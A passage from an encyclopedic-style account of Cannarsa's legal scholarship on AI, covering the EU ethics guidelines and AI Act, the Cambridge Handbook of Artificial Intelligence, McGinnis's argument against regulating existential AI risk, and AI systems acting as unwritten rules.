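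Cannarsa wrote about the guidelines in his chapter *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2021) in the *Cambridge Handbook of Lawyering in the Digital Age*. According to the publisher's summary, he explains that regulators around the world had preferred to watch the technology and assess its effects before proposing anything, because new laws might quickly become obsolete. Lawyers had also been slow, taking an interest in AI long after ethicists did.

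Cannarsa thinks lawyers can no longer stay out of the debate about AI. In his view, they have to settle whether existing rules can cope with the changes in the economy and society, and whether using AI in legal practice is compatible with the founding principles of the legal order. If new rules are needed, lawyers will have to work out what they should contain and how to make them last as the technology changes.

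His account of regulators was already becoming outdated when the chapter came out in November 2021, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act that April. But the worry he described was well founded, since the Commission's proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many medical devices and recruitment tools. Other systems face lighter duties or none. Several of the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, robustness, transparency and data governance, closely resemble the 2019 ethics guidelines. Much of what the guidelines recommended has therefore become binding law for these systems,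 with fines for firms that break it.

A practice note by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2025) on assessing harm from AI describes the same change, in which intergovernmental bodies favoured ethical rules and self-regulation for a time and the EU then moved to accountability and liability. Liability is the weaker of the two. The maker of the insulin app can be fined under the AI Act, but the Act gives the wearer no right to compensation. The withdrawn directive would have made it easier to sue over breaches of the Act.

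According to UCLy, Cannarsa has contributed since January 2023 to a report on AI and financial services by the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière de Paris, a committee on legal questions for the city's financial centre.

### A handbook whose contributors disagree

*The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Cannarsa edited with DiMatteo and Poncibò, has 28 chapters in seven parts. It begins with an introduction to the technology, then covers contracts and company law, liability, physical machines such as cars and medical robots, intellectual property, and ethics, and ends with the future of AI. The liability part pairs an American chapter on whether existing tort theories are ready for AI with a continental European one, the kind of comparison Cannarsa has made since his thesis.

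The publisher's description calls regulatory proposals "urgently needed", but in the second-to-last chapter, *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), John McGinnis argues that there is an overwhelming case against regulating AI now to prevent risks to humanity's existence. He says regulators would hold back useful work because they could not tell which lines of research were dangerous, partly because the risks are neither imminent nor probable. National rules might give rogue states an advantage, and he thinks an international agreement would fail because nobody could check whether another country was secretly doing forbidden research. He would instead subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, which he says would also teach people more about the dangers.

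McGinnis's premise that the risks are remote was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now. It is also unclear how the officials who hand out the subsidies could tell dangerous research from safe research if regulators can't. He could reply that a badly aimed subsidy does less damage than a badly aimed ban, which is true if the danger is small but much less convincing if it is large. His point about verification is stronger, because it holds even for people who take the danger seriously.

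### When AI makes the rules

Poncibò and Cannarsa close the handbook with *AI and the Law* (2022). According to the publisher's summary, they hope legal rules can frame the progress of AI and limit abuse, but call this hope "tentative" because technology seriously challenges the theory and practice of law in every legal tradition. They also think AI is already changing how people understand the law. They describe it as a "regulatory technology" that can produce normative effects, meaning it can act like a rule about what people may do. Some of these effects may conflict with public laws and regulations.

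A video platform's copyright filter illustrates this (again, the example is not theirs). EU law lets people use parts of other people's works for quotation and parody. Suppose a platform trains a system to find copied material, and it recognises a song but can't tell that the song is being used in a parody, so it blocks a video that the law allows. The maker can complain, but that takes time, and the video was about this week's news. After this happens two or three times, the maker stops using songs, and other people who hear about it stop too.

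The law still permits parody, but the rule in force on this platform is "no songs". No parliament passed that rule, and perhaps nobody at the platform chose it. Similarly, a recruitment system may learn from past decisions to mark down gaps in a CV. This in effect penalises many women who took time off to have children, and an employer who openly adopted the same rule could well be breaking discrimination law.

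This goes further than the smart contracts Cannarsa had written about earlier, whose parties can at least read the rule before they accept it, or pay someone to read it for them. A rule that an AI system has learned may not be written down anywhere, and it can change when the firm retrains the system.

The word "normative" fits at least those systems whose decisions people learn to anticipate. A sceptic could object that people can break a norm, while the filter leaves the parodist no choice. But the makers who gave up songs guessed what the filter would accept and changed their behaviour in advance, much as people do with a rule.

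It also gives a reason for the word "tentative". A legislator has to know that a statute exists before amending it, but somebody must test an AI system to discover a rule it has learned. Still, EU copyright law already requires large video platforms to offer a complaints procedure with human review, and the AI Act requires human oversight of recruitment systems. Such rules work best when the affected person knows that a system made the decision and has time to object.

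### Reception

The 2022 handbook has been received favourably, though some of the praise comes from people with ties to the book. The first two endorsements the publisher prints are from Roger Brownsword, who wrote the foreword, and Ugo Pagallo, who teaches at Turin, as Poncibò does. Tania Sourdin's review in the journal *Prometheus*, *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is more independent. She called the handbook "an outstanding book that provides much food for thought", in a passage the publisher selected.

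*Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a later Cambridge volume, cites the handbook's contribution on whether AI could have legal personality. Andrew Bell, a chief justice in Australia, lists the 2021 and 2022 handbooks among Cambridge's recent works on AI and law in *Book Review* (2025), but he was reviewing a different book and does not evaluate them.
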